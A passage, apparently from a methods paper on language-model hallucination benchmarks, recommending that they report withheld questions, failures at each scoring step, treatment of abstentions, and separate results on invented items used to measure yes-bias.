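The benchmark should also list the withheld questions and, if possible, the model's results on them. Asking every question provides these results and avoids the selection bias described earlier. Researchers can then compare models on all the questions or on a shared set, as well as on each model's own set. If the check has several steps, they should report how many questions fail at each step. In *OntoFact*, for example, a model that accepts "N/A" as a birthplace has a different problem from one that rejects the true city,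 but a single error rate combines the two.

Readers also need to know how the scoring treats abstentions, partly correct answers and omissions. Wu and colleagues define the hallucination rate as 100 minus the score, so breaking a word limit can raise the rate. Jackson and colleagues count only incorrect answers.

Finally, the benchmark should include invented items, as PhantomBench does, and report their results separately, because an overall average would depend on how many the designer chose to include. A few hundred are enough for a useful estimate. If a model answers yes when asked whether it knows 10 of 200 invented items, its false-pass rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If it answers yes to none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. If Oh and colleagues had included 200 invented airports, the results would have shown how many of Mistral's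 1,496 yes answers about real airports came from yes bias.
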